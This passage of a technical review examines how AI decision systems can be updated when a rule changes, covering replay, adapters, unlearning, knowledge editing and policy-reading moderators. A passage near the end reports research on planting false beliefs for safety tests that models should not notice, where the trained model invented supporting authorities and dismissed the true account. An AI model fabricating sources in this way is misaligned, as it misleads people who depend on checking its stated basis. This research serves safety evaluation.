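More selective replay could make the problem worse. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) chooses what to replay based on what the model is forgetting, and it matched or beat carefully tuned fixed mixtures when adapting language models to new subjects. But when the housing model learns the new limit, it should forget the approvals between 1,700 and 2,000. A method that replays whatever the model has forgotten would pick these approvals first.

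A related method, described in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), uses examples that the model generates itself instead of stored cases. This would help an agency that must delete old files. A housing model trained on the old limit would generate examples that follow that limit.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CAMR*, describe a replay system that archives an old record when a new fact replaces it and never trains on that record again. They tested the system on a language model with 8 billion weights that had to learn 100,000 factual updates. Without replay, the share of correct answers fell from 60.7% after 3,000 updates to 45.8% at the end. With random replay, it stayed near 90%. After 3,000 updates, their system reached 93.7%, compared with 88.0% for random replay. The system also changes how the model trains on new facts, so the filter on old records may not explain the whole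 difference.

Outdated facts are easier to filter out than outdated decisions. When a country gets a new president, a program can match the new record to the old one because both name the country's president. But a statute that sets a limit of 1,700 does not list the 10,000 approvals it makes obsolete, so the agency has to identify them, as it would for relabelling.

### One adapter for each period

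Separate adapters can store what a model learned in each period. T.Y.S.S and Vuong's system starts with one adapter and adds another when new judgments become unusually hard to predict, leaving the older adapters unchanged. For each new text, it blends the adapters, giving more weight to those trained on the most similar texts. The table shows perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

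| Training | Human rights judgments | EU judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.22 | 5.28 |
| One adapter | 2.53 | 4.72 |
| Growing set of adapters | 2.46 | 4.65 |
| Best replay method | 2.45 | 4.63 |

A single adapter accounts for most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. The growing set of adapters does about as well as replay, which needs 30% more training data. The growing set updates only 0.8% as many weights as replay and stores no old cases, but it takes 12% longer to produce an answer.

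This design would need changes to work for the housing grant. Applications look the same in July as in June, so the system would not add an adapter. Even with two adapters, a household earning 1,850 would resemble the training cases of both, and the system would blend the two limits. The agency should instead start a new adapter on 1 July and use the governing date to choose between the adapters.

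*TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses dates to choose among language models trained on separate two-year slices of text from 2013 to 2024. It switches off every model whose slice ends after the date of the question. For the June appeal, this would keep out decisions made under the new limit. But for the October application, the models trained on decisions under the old limit would stay on and could outweigh the newest model. The slices would also have to be divided at the dates when rules take effect, because a two-year slice that includes 1 July contains decisions made under both limits.

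*Examining and Adapting Time for Multilingual Classification via Mixture of Temporal Experts* (2025) also uses modules for different periods, in classifiers that cover several languages. Liu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging*, give more weight to the period modules they expect to be close to the coming period, and report improvements of up to 69% over earlier methods. Such forecasts suit gradual trends, but nobody could predict the legislature's choice of 1,700 from trends in past decisions.

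Prior and colleagues make a similar objection to ChronosLex and LexTempus, which adapt only after new law appears in their training data. A new adapter for the housing grant has no cases to learn from on 1 July unless the agency supplies relabelled ones. Frequent amendments also shorten the period each adapter covers, which leaves it fewer cases to learn from.

### Removing overturned decisions from a model

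Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training cases from a finished model. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) lists removing outdated data among the uses of unlearning. The most rigorous method is to retrain the model without the chosen cases. *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) describes this as impractical for large models, since training Llama 2 70B, a 2023 language model, took about 1.7 million hours of chip time. Researchers therefore often approximate retraining.

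Even perfect unlearning would not teach the housing model the new limit. Without the 10,000 outdated approvals, the archive contains only grants for incomes below 1,700 and refusals for incomes of 2,000 or more. A model that places its limit in the middle of that gap would set it at 1,850. If incomes are spread evenly, it would still wrongly approve half of the affected households, or 1,000 a year instead of 2,000. Similarly, deleting *Cossey* from a model's training data would not teach it what the court decided in *Goodwin*.

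*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes between removing information from a model and suppressing certain outputs. The housing agency could suppress every grant to a household with an income between 1,700 and 2,000. The October applicant would then be correctly refused, but the household appealing the decision from June would be wrongly refused.

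## Can a new rule be edited directly into a model's weights?

Knowledge editing changes selected weights of a language model so that the model gives a new answer on one matter and keeps its other answers. It needs little more than the new answer, whereas retraining needs thousands of decided or relabelled cases. If the housing agency's language model has learned that the income limit is 2,000, an engineer could try to replace the number on the morning of 1 July. The agency would need a copy of the weights, so it could not edit a commercial model that it reaches only over the internet.

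### How an edit works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a block of weights called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works roughly like a lookup table. When the model reads "housing grant", a list of numbers called the key goes into the table. Another list comes out, the value, which carries what the model associates with the grant. Changing an association takes three steps:

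1. Find the layers that carry it. In a method called causal tracing, the engineer has the model complete "The income limit for the housing grant is" and records the probability of "2,000". Adding noise to the words "housing grant" lowers that probability. The engineer then restores the original internal state in one layer at a time, and edits the layers that bring back most of the lost probability.
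2. Compute a new value that makes "1,700" the likely continuation and disturbs other predictions about the grant as little as possible.
3. Change the weights so that the old key leads to the new value, while other keys still lead to their old values.

ROME, an editor from 2022, did this for one fact in one layer. MEMIT, which followed the same year, spread the change over several layers and handled many facts at once. Its third step is a least-squares problem, which Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) set out in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*. MEMIT chooses the new weights Ŵ that minimise

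‖Ŵ K_E − V_E‖² + λ ‖Ŵ K_0 − W_0 K_0‖²

W_0 stands for the original weights, K_E for the keys of the edited facts and V_E for their new values. K_0 holds the keys of facts that should stay the same, and λ sets how much those facts count. The squared double bars denote a sum of squared differences, so the first term is large when the edit fails and the second is large when the edit has side effects.

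A toy example shows why the second term matters. Suppose each key has only two numbers, and the value is the income limit. The housing grant has the key (1, 0), a separate heating grant has the key (0.6, 0.8), and the weights are (2,000, 375). Multiplying each key by the weights and adding gives a limit of 2,000 for housing and 1,500 for heating. Lowering the first weight to 1,700 corrects the housing limit but also lowers the heating limit to 1,320, because the two keys overlap. With the second term, the solution is (1,700, 600), which corrects the housing limit to 1,700 and keeps the heating limit at 1,500. A real model holds so many overlapping associations that an edit can rarely preserve them all.

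Later editing methods try to limit this damage. AlphaEdit allows only weight changes that leave the outputs for a set of protected facts unchanged. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (Wan, Lao and colleagues, 2025) adds a neuron to the model and generates that neuron's weights anew for each question. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small network that swaps in a new internal representation whenever the text names an edited subject. It handled 10,000 edits at once. But the name of the housing grant appears in both the June appeal and the October application, so the network would make the swap in both.

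### How researchers score an edit

Most studies use some version of these measures, though the names vary:

| Measure | Example after the edit | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (the edit itself) | What is the income limit for the housing grant? | 1,700 |
| Generality (rewordings) | How much can a household earn and still get the grant? | Less than 1,700 |
| Portability (consequences) | Does a household earning 1,850 qualify in October? | No |
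| Related locality (other facts about the subject) | Where do applicants send the form? | Same as before |
| Unrelated locality (everything else) | A school maths problem | Same as before |

The question "What was the limit in June?" also tests related locality, and the correct answer is still 2,000. An editor will get it wrong if it replaces 2,000 with 1,700 as if correcting an error, rather than recording that the limit changed on a particular date.

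Scores depend heavily on how strictly researchers mark the answers. Park and colleagues count an edit as successful only if the model's answer contains the new fact and never mentions the old one. Two older editing methods scored 0% to 1% on this test after 1,000 edits. The test is too strict for a statute in one respect, because it would fail the answer "The limit was 2,000 until June and is now 1,700".

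### Why a rule is harder to edit than a fact

ROME and MEMIT expect a fact in three parts, such as "housing grant – income limit – 1,700". A statute is rarely that simple. Suppose the housing statute also contains these provisions:

- Large families may earn 300 more than the ordinary limit.
- Disabled applicants have their own limit of 2,400.
- Every household that receives the grant also gets a heating allowance.

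The new limit then has different effects on different cases:

| Case | Old rule | Correct decision now | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household earning 1,850, October application | Grant | Refuse | The ordinary limit fell |
| Household earning 1,850, appeal from June | Grant | Grant | The old limit governs |
| Large family earning 2,100, October application | Grant | Refuse | Its limit fell from 2,300 to 2,000 |
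| Disabled applicant earning 2,100, October application | Grant | Grant | The separate limit did not change |
| Heating allowance for a household earning 1,850, October | Pay | Do not pay | It depends on the grant |

An edit that changes only the sentence could leave the model granting all five. An edit that affects too many cases could also lower the limit for disabled applicants or apply 1,700 to the appeal.

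The engineer could instead edit in the decisions one by one, but there are 300 whole-number incomes from 1,700 to 1,999, and each would need versions for different dates and family types. Some applicants also report weekly wages and a pension that the model must first add up. The edit has to change the number the model uses in its reasoning, wherever the model uses it. A classifier that has learned only from cases, such as the networks that Steging and colleagues trained on pensioners' claims, may not contain such a number.

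### Where a model keeps a rule

One study suggests that different parts of a model handle a rule's wording and its application. In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed 200 rules from mathematics and physics, each given as a formula, a description in words and a worked instance. For example, they changed the geometric mean of two numbers from the square root of their product to the square root of their sum, so the worked instance for 16 and 9 gives 5 instead of 12.

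Causal tracing on four language models with 6 to 8 billion weights showed that formulas and descriptions depended most on early layers, and worked instances on middle layers. In GPT-J, the early layers were 2 to 4 and the middle layers were 13 to 15. If the same is true of statutes, an edit to "the limit is 1,700" could change the model's answers to questions about the limit without changing its decisions on applications.

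Wang and colleagues therefore make two changes, one in the early layers for the formula and description and another in the middle layers for the instance. Compared with the best older method, this raised the score for applying the rule to numbers by 13.9 points on average, and the score for consistency across the three forms by 50.2 points. Much of the second gain may come from how the methods were compared, because the new method received all three forms of a rule together, while the older editors worked on each form separately and the researchers averaged their results. The altered rules also had no exceptions or effective dates.

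### Do the consequences follow?

Some editors also try to work out the consequences of an edit and add them to the model. *ChainEdit* (2025) does this with logical rules, but these don't always determine what else should change. In the paper's own example, two people who become siblings should have the same father, but the rule doesn't determine whose father that is. ChainEdit lists both possibilities and lets the user choose. The housing statute could pose the same problem. If an official notice gave only the new limit of 2,000 for large families, either the ordinary limit had fallen to 1,700 or the extra 300 had been removed.

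In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) automatically generated questions about the consequences of edited facts. A program searched a database of facts for regularities, and a language model turned them into questions. The researchers then edited versions of GPT-2 and compared their scores on the edited facts with their scores on the consequences. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by word overlap with the correct answer.

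The largest gap was 24 points, for a constrained form of fine-tuning that scored 24.6 on the edited facts and 0.5 on their consequences. On the smallest model, ROME scored 16.4 on the facts and 8.7 on the consequences. But a third method, which changes individual neurons, scored 1.3 on the facts and 14.3 on the consequences. Its edits mostly failed, so they are unlikely to explain its score on consequences, and some of the questions probably test things the model already knew.

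Some of the consequences the benchmark tests don't follow from the edits. In the paper's main example, the researchers change an actress's citizenship from British to Australian and expect her husband's nationality to change too, because spouses usually share one. Such examples, the low scores on direct edits, and the age of GPT-2 make the benchmark weak evidence about how current models would handle a statute.

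### Spreading too far or not far enough

In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested 13 newer models with 1 to 123 billion weights. They arranged facts from economics, physics, history and biology in hierarchies, from broad concepts to specific examples, and changed facts at each level. They compared AlphaEdit with an unlearning method they had adapted to replace an old answer with a new one.

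Editing reached 50% to 60% accuracy on changed material in economics, its best subject, while unlearning never exceeded about 30%. Unlearning did less damage to unrelated subjects, where accuracy was 63% to 82%. The models learned changes to specific examples almost perfectly, but accuracy levelled off sooner for broad concepts, on which many other facts depend. An income limit that other provisions depend on is closer to a broad concept.

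The researchers also had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, look for six kinds of failure in open-ended answers:

| Failure | Editing | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| The old answer survives | 20% | 35% |
| The change spreads to related facts | 35% | 15% |
| Answers contradict each other | 30% | 12% |
| Performance on unrelated tasks falls | 18% | 10% |
| The model follows instructions less well | 22% | 18% |
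| The model invents more | 5% | 4% |

The editing column adds up to 130%, so the categories must overlap. Luo and colleagues also contradict themselves about whether changes to broad or narrow concepts spread further. Still, contradictory answers from a model would be a serious problem for the housing agency, because it could state that the income limit is 1,700 and then approve a household earning 1,850.

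As the number of training examples grew, accuracy on direct questions about the new fact stopped rising or fell, and the model still gave the old answer when asked about the same fact in reverse.

In one of the paper's comparisons, which used ten examples, editing scored 25% on the changed facts in an 8-billion-weight model, while unlearning and a common form of fine-tuning each scored 16.7%. The questions had four options, so editing did no better than guessing, which would also score 25%.

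### When the case file mentions the old rule

Researchers usually test an edit by asking the model a question with no other text. But a decision model reads a case file first, and the housing agency's files contain many letters that mention a limit of 2,000.

Park and colleagues measured how such text affects an edited model. Suppose an engineer edits a model so that Tim Cook works for Amazon. If someone first asks about the iPhone, the model may again answer that he works for Apple. The researchers built a test set of 21,782 edited facts, each with sentences to put before the question. They then made 1,000 edits to Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights. The table shows how often the model gave the new answer without mentioning the old one. CoRE is the researchers' own method.

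| Text before the question | MEMIT | CoRE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Something linked to the old answer | 72.7% | 83.1% |
| The old answer itself | 46.4% | 55.4% |

CoRE computes each edit with distracting words in front of the question and penalises differences between the resulting internal states. This helps, but an old award letter in the file could still undo almost half of the edits. The strict marking may exaggerate the problem, since a model is more likely to mention the old answer when it has just read it.

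MEMIT's success also depends on where the text comes from. In a separate comparison that graded shorter answers, text linked to the old answer reduced MEMIT's success to 86.5% when it came before the question, and to 73.9% when it came from the user, as it does when a caseworker pastes a file into a chat system.

One older editor, EMMET, still succeeded 78% of the time when the text mentioned the old answer, but its edits cut the model's score on a test of common sense from 74.5% to 0.9%. Even MEMIT and CoRE reduced the share of correct answers about neighbouring facts, from 48% before the edits to 35% with either method.

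### Editing in a whole section of a statute

If a single sentence is too little, an engineer could try to edit in the full text of the amended section. MEMIT and AlphaEdit do this poorly because they change the model's internal state at only one word, whose influence fades as the answer gets longer. Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested both methods in *AnyEdit* and found that they performed much worse once the new text exceeded about 30 tokens, which is little more than 20 English words and much shorter than most statutory sections.

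AnyEdit splits the new text into chunks. It edits the model to produce the first chunk, then adds that chunk to the input and edits the model to produce the second, and so on. On one collection of long passages, the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 edited with AnyEdit scored 93 out of 100 for overlap with the new text, compared with 30 for MEMIT, 27 for AlphaEdit and 24 for the unedited model. Adding AnyEdit to existing editors lengthened each edit by about a quarter, to between 20 and 30 seconds.

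Rewording the question sometimes undid much of the gain. On a second collection, the overlap score fell from 96 for the original questions to 47 for rewordings. The researchers measured only how closely the answer resembled the target text, so a model could score well by reproducing the new section word for word and still approve a household earning 1,850.

### A legal test: Singapore's regulations

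Nguyen, Pham and Sun (2025), in *AUTOLAW*, tried editing on legal material. They had a language model write 3,150 scenarios in which someone subtly breaks one of five Singapore regulations, on alcohol, parking, chewing gum, trains and smoking. In one, a commuter sneaks a bite of a sandwich on a train. The researchers used ten editing methods to write 80% of the scenarios into the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, along with the answer that each one broke the law and a reason why. They tested on the rest.

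Most of the methods damaged the model so badly that its answers were useless. One method, WISE, scored well on both the edited and the new scenarios, apparently because the edited model answered "yes" to everything. Every scenario was a violation, so "yes" was always right. Only unrelated reading questions, such as one about an American football game, revealed the problem. Similarly, a housing model that refused everyone would pass a test containing only households that should now be refused.

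Nguyen and colleagues conclude that editing is unsuitable for detecting violations. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because they edited thousands of individual cases into the model instead of the rules themselves, and none of the regulations had changed. Fine-tuning that showed the model a right and a wrong answer for each scenario worked much better, raising the same model's F1 score by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. But all the examples with the answer "no" came from the reading questions, so the model could have learned to distinguish questions about Singapore from questions about football without learning what the regulations allow.

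Their own system does not change the models' weights. It finds a similar generated case and takes a vote among the models that judged that case best. With five models voting, it detected 85% to 90% of violations, compared with 67% to 78% for five models chosen at random. These tests also contained only violations, so a system that always reported a violation would have scored 100%.

### Fine-tuning on invented documents

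Another approach, synthetic document fine-tuning, returns to training but uses documents instead of decided cases. A language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook pages and reports that take the new fact for granted, and the engineer trains the target model on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with AlphaEdit and with putting the fact in the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. The comparison used 24 false facts, one at a time, on a version of Llama with 70 billion weights.

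The method starts from a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact is true, including the fact's background and consequences. It generates 40,000 documents from this description, then adds 40,000 ordinary web pages so that the model does not bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

The tests went beyond direct questions. One false fact was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model that someone had trained it on something false, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns.

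AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a fact without the rest. Models that received the fact in the prompt used it in related tasks but often abandoned it under pressure. The document-trained models used the facts and defended them, except for facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but flagged it as false when asked to find errors in a text.

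A new income limit is plausible, so it should be among the easier facts to teach. The method also suits statutes better than a one-line edit does, because the housing agency's description could include the effective date, the rule for large families and the treatment of pending appeals, and the documents could contain worked decisions from before and after 1 July. But Slocum and colleagues tested whether a new fact displaces an old one, while the agency needs the model to keep the old limit for June cases. None of the experiments in this section, with documents or with direct edits, put a real amendment into a model.

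Models also sometimes decline to answer questions about events after their knowledge cutoff. When Slocum and colleagues asked such questions, the original model declined half the time, and the document-trained model still declined 20% of the time. The reported scores exclude these refusals.

Every new set of facts also requires writing new documents and retraining the model. Sutradhar and Roger (*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, 2026) tried to avoid this by training one model to treat any fact in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on documents about up to 10,000 false facts, with each document preceded by its fact. On simple questions about facts it had not seen in training, the model's score rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000. Under repeated questioning, it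 abandoned the false facts more often than models trained on a single fact did. It also did worse on events after its knowledge cutoff, and a new statute would be such an event for an older model.

The researchers want such models for safety tests, in which a model must not notice that someone has planted a fact. They count an answer as a failure if it follows the planted fact but names the prompt as its source. The original model scored so low partly because it almost always named the prompt when it followed a planted fact. After training, the model invented supporting authorities and dismissed the true account as outdated. A benefit agency needs a model that names its real source, because a household can check a refusal only if the letter cites the actual rule behind it.

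## Can a model apply a new policy without being retrained?

Retraining and editing both put the new rule inside the model's weights. An institution can also keep the rule outside the model, where staff can change it directly. Four designs do this, at least in part:

| Design | How the system decides a case | What the housing agency changes on 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| Policy as input | A model reads the written rule together with the application | "2,000" becomes "1,700" in the text |
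| Case library | The system finds similar past cases and counts their decisions | 10,000 old approvals become refusals |
| Separate models | One model describes the application and another applies the rule | Only the second model |
| Rules as code | A model finds the facts and a program applies the rule | One number in the program |

The agency could also keep the old text, labels or code for the June appeal, as long as it has a way to select the version in force on the right date. Most of the evidence on these designs comes from content moderation, where policies change often.

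### Training a model to read the policy

A model can receive a written policy and still not use it. If nearly every policy in its training data bans the same insults, the model can label posts correctly without using the policies.

The training method in *CoPE* keeps a model from succeeding by judging the post alone. The same post appears several times in the training data, each time with a different policy and the label that policy requires. For example, a broad hate speech policy bans subtle slights against many groups, while a narrow one bans only violent threats against a few. A post with a subtle slight breaks the first policy but not the second, so a model that ignored the policy would get one of the two labels wrong.

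The developers covered seven subjects: hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and incivility. For each, they wrote a moderately strict policy and four variations, from very permissive to very strict. For some subjects, they also made three to five small changes to each version, such as removing one group from the list of protected groups. This produced 15 to 25 policies for each of those subjects, each with its own labels for the same posts.

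To label the posts, they compared two wordings of each policy:

1. A person writes the policy.
2. A language model rewrites it in different words with the same meaning, and a person tidies up the result.
3. SafetyKit, a moderation tool based on GPT-4, labels the posts under each wording.
4. People review only the posts whose two labels differ, and choose the label that fits the policy better.
5. They clarify the policy and repeat the process until the two sets of labels agree with an F1 score above 0.9.

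The finished model has 9 billion weights and outputs only 0 or 1. The developers tested it on posts and policy variations kept out of training. The table gives F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for CoPE and two older general-purpose models.

| Subject | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91 | 87 | 73 |
| Hate speech, outside dataset | 84 | 84 | 74 |
| Incivility | 90 | 75 | 49 |
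| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 64 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 70 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | 50 |

CoPE did worst on harassment. Almost a third of the posts it flagged were allowed under the policy, and it missed 22% of the violations. The developers don't know whether inconsistent labels or the subject itself caused these errors. They say they also tested CoPE on violent threats and drug sales, but they give no scores for either.

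These results suggest that a small model can learn to follow a written policy. But the test policies were variations on the training policies, written by the same team in the same format, and a new statute would differ more from what the model was trained on. The scores also combine posts that get the same label under every policy with posts whose label depends on the policy, and only the latter test whether the model follows the policy it is given.

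### How clear does the policy have to be?

This kind of training works only if each policy gives every post one correct label. *CoPE* sets the minimum at an F1 of 0.9 between people who apply the policy independently. The developers instead checked the agreement between one tool's labels under two wordings of the policy.

People who have only the written text may agree much less. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) gives the example of guidelines for identifying texts that claim credit. Coders who trained together over several rounds reached an agreement of 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Independent coders who had only the published guidelines reached about 0.43. These are not F1 scores, so they can't be compared directly with 0.9. But the gap between them suggests that much of the trained coders' agreement came from discussions that a model given only the guidelines would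 have no access to.

An income limit of 1,700 would easily meet the 0.9 standard. A clause that allowed grants in cases of "exceptional hardship" probably would not, because officials and courts interpret such a phrase case by case. CoPE's policies also avoid anything a reader can't determine from the post itself, such as whether a claim is true or what its author intended, but courts and benefit agencies decide such questions every day.

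### OpenAI's policy reader and newer models

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that reason about a supplied policy before labelling a text. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which the models applied several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if the label was right under every policy.

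| Model | Correct under all policies |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal model) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% |

The scores understate how well the models apply individual policies. If a test included seven policies and a model got each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would score only 48%, because it would have to get all seven right. The training clearly helped, since the larger model scored almost 14 points higher than its base model.

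OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. So although the housing agency can use a policy reader from 1 July, when there are no new decisions to train on, a retrained classifier might perform better later.

Reasoning about every post also takes a lot of computing power, so OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its Safety Reasoner examines. This arrangement could keep an old rule in effect after the policy changes. Suppose a platform bans a type of advertisement that it used to allow. If the fast classifier was trained on earlier decisions, it may label those ads harmless and not pass them to the model that reads the policy, so updating the policy text would change very little.

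Newer policy readers are small enough to run on far more content. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA model with 4 billion weights that handles a text and its policy in about 33 milliseconds. It averaged an F1 of 0.85 on two tests with custom policies, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier model. The average was still 0.85 when the model reasoned first. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) turns moderation into a yes-or-no question for a model with 3 billion weights. *SingGuard* (2026) bases each verdict on the current policy, so a model may call a harmful text safe if no current rule covers it. A policy reader needs to behave this way when an institution repeals a rule.

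An outside test was less flattering. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky by hand and gave models the platform's policy, which runs to about 3,000 words. These are the results for 1,000 randomly chosen posts:

| System | Policy it applied | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | Bluesky's | 0.60 |
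| Llama 4 | Bluesky's | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 | Bluesky's | 0.41 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 0.24 |
| Bluesky's own system | Bluesky's | 0.22 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Its own list of harms | 0.14 |
| Shieldstral | Bluesky's | 0.13 |

Shieldstral caught 96% of the violations but flagged 34% of all posts, whereas the human labellers flagged 2.7%. Llama Guard 4 is a version of Llama 4 that Meta trained on a fixed list of harms. Giving it Bluesky's policy improved its score, but it still did worse than Llama 4 with the same policy. Training on one fixed policy seems to have made the model harder to steer with another. Only about 27 of the 1,000 posts broke the rules, so small differences in the table mean little.

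The amount of detail mattered too. When Majumdar and colleagues added specific rules and exceptions to the short definitions, models flagged roughly half as many posts, and F1 rose by up to 25%. A one-sentence summary of the new housing rule might therefore work less well than the full text. Majumdar and colleagues leave open how models respond when a platform changes its policy.

### When a model follows its usual policy instead

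In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested whether models respond when a rule is repealed. They took conversations that broke a rule on a list and deleted only that rule, which changed the correct verdict from "unsafe" to "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically to read supplied policies, gave the new verdict in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first.

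In most cases, then, DynaGuard kept enforcing the deleted rule. A few of those verdicts may be defensible, since some of the remaining rules may have overlapped with the deleted one. The comparison may also make Qwen3-4B look better than it is. It was poor at finding violations even with the full list, with an F1 of about 27 out of 100, and a model that calls most things safe will often be right after a rule is repealed.

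The order of the rules also affected accuracy, although it should make no difference. DynaGuard's accuracy on another dataset fell from 81.7% to 74.2% when Li and colleagues rearranged the rules. An agency that inserted an amendment in the middle of a policy could therefore change decisions unrelated to the amendment.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the same problem with images. For example, one policy might allow nudity in medical teaching while a policy for families bans it everywhere. The paper used 2,000 tests built from 265 images and 28 policies, and nearly every image was allowed in some tests and banned in others. Besides accuracy, it reported a score that rewards a model only for handling these changes of verdict correctly.

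| Model | Accuracy | Score for changed verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 45.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 18.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 1.6 |

People were right 89% of the time. Llama Guard 4 almost never adjusted correctly to the policy, yet its accuracy was just above 50%. The three large commercial models are no longer the newest, and their successors may do better.

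Song and colleagues trained their own model on pairs in which the image stays the same and the policy changes. The training adds this penalty:

penalty = max(0, m − (score under the banning policy − score under the allowing policy))

Each score measures how strongly the model leans towards "unsafe", and m is the gap the researchers want between the two scores. If m is 1 and the scores are 2.0 and 1.8, the gap is 0.2 and the penalty is 0.8. A model that judges only the image gives both scores the same value, so its penalty is always the full m.

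PolicyShiftGuard was 86.3% accurate on policies like those in its training data. On unfamiliar policies its accuracy fell to 69.9%, below Gemini 3 Flash's 78.3%, though it still scored higher on changed verdicts, 70.4 against 55.9. An agency that relied on such a model would want to know how closely a new statute resembles the policies the model was trained on.

Old examples in the prompt can also override a new written policy. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) gave language models definitions that conflicted with labelled examples. Changing the examples' labels changed the models' answers, and the written definitions reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. If the housing agency put the new limit in the prompt but left in sample approvals from spring, the model might follow those approvals instead of the new limit.

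A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show whether it has followed a new policy. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given.

### Letting past cases vote

CaseLaw, a system from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, doesn't read the policy when it decides a case. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, describe a library of past posts whose current labels determine the outcome. A new post goes through four steps:

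1. **Extraction.** A model called NoteCap turns the post's text, images, video and speech into a fixed form. It usually quotes six to eight suspicious passages word for word, summarises the main claim in 150 to 200 words, and records the topic, subtopic and style of expression.
2. **Retrieval.** A second model converts this description into a list of numbers, arranged so that similar descriptions get similar lists. The system then finds the 16 closest cases in a library of 40,000.
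3. **Thresholds.** Every stored case has its own minimum similarity and counts only if the new post reaches it. Cases with subtle signs of hostility have higher thresholds, so that they don't affect posts that are only loosely similar.
4. **Voting.** Each remaining case casts one vote for its current label. If two labels tie, the one with the higher average similarity wins. If no case passes its threshold, a person decides.

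The test concerned posts that set men and women against each other, each given one of four labels from "safe" to "high risk". The researchers then revised the policy to exempt personal sadness without hostility, constructive advice, legal education that mentions no real controversy, and factual statements about one individual. The revision changed the labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts.

Suppose someone writes about missing a former partner, and nine of the 16 retrieved cases pass their thresholds. Under the old policy, five of them are labeled "medium risk" and four "safe", so the post counts as medium risk. Moderators then relabel three of the five as "safe" because the sadness exemption covers them. Seven of the nine cases are now labeled "safe", so the post counts as safe, although no model has changed.

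NoteCap's descriptions greatly improved the system's results in a test with 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe posts. When the system compared raw posts, 66.0% of those it called safe were actually safe. The figure rose to 73.0% with ordinary summaries and 85.6% with NoteCap. The system avoids retraining after a policy change, but only because the researchers first annotated 100,000 posts to train NoteCap.

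It also needs a large and balanced library. The macro-F1 was 64.0 with 1,000 cases and 83.8 with 40,000. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, the score dropped to 69.3, and the system found only 51.4% of the posts with the label it recognised least well. A new category of violation would start with hardly any cases in the library.

A library of decided cases seems better suited to judging "exceptional hardship" than to applying an income limit. A household earning 1,690 looks almost identical to one earning 1,710, but after 1 July only the first should get the grant. Similarity between descriptions doesn't show which side of the limit an application falls on, so the model could wrongly refuse an eligible household if most of the similar cases were refused.

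### Did the competing systems get the new labels?

Lu and colleagues compared CaseLaw with several alternatives before and after the revision. The table shows the precision and recall of each, averaged over the four labels. Precision measures what share of the posts given a label deserve it, and recall measures what share of the posts that deserve a label get it.

| System | Labels or text after the revision | Precision | Recall |
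|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | New labels | 84.6 → 82.9 | 83.9 → 82.8 |
| Class-RAG | Not stated | 79.5 → 66.0 | 78.6 → 66.1 |
| Fine-tuned model | Not stated | 77.2 → 65.1 | 76.6 → 65.6 |
| Model with fixed examples | Old labels | 64.9 → 54.1 | 64.9 → 53.8 |
| Model with policy text only | Version not stated | 49.8 → 45.9 | 49.8 → 46.1 |

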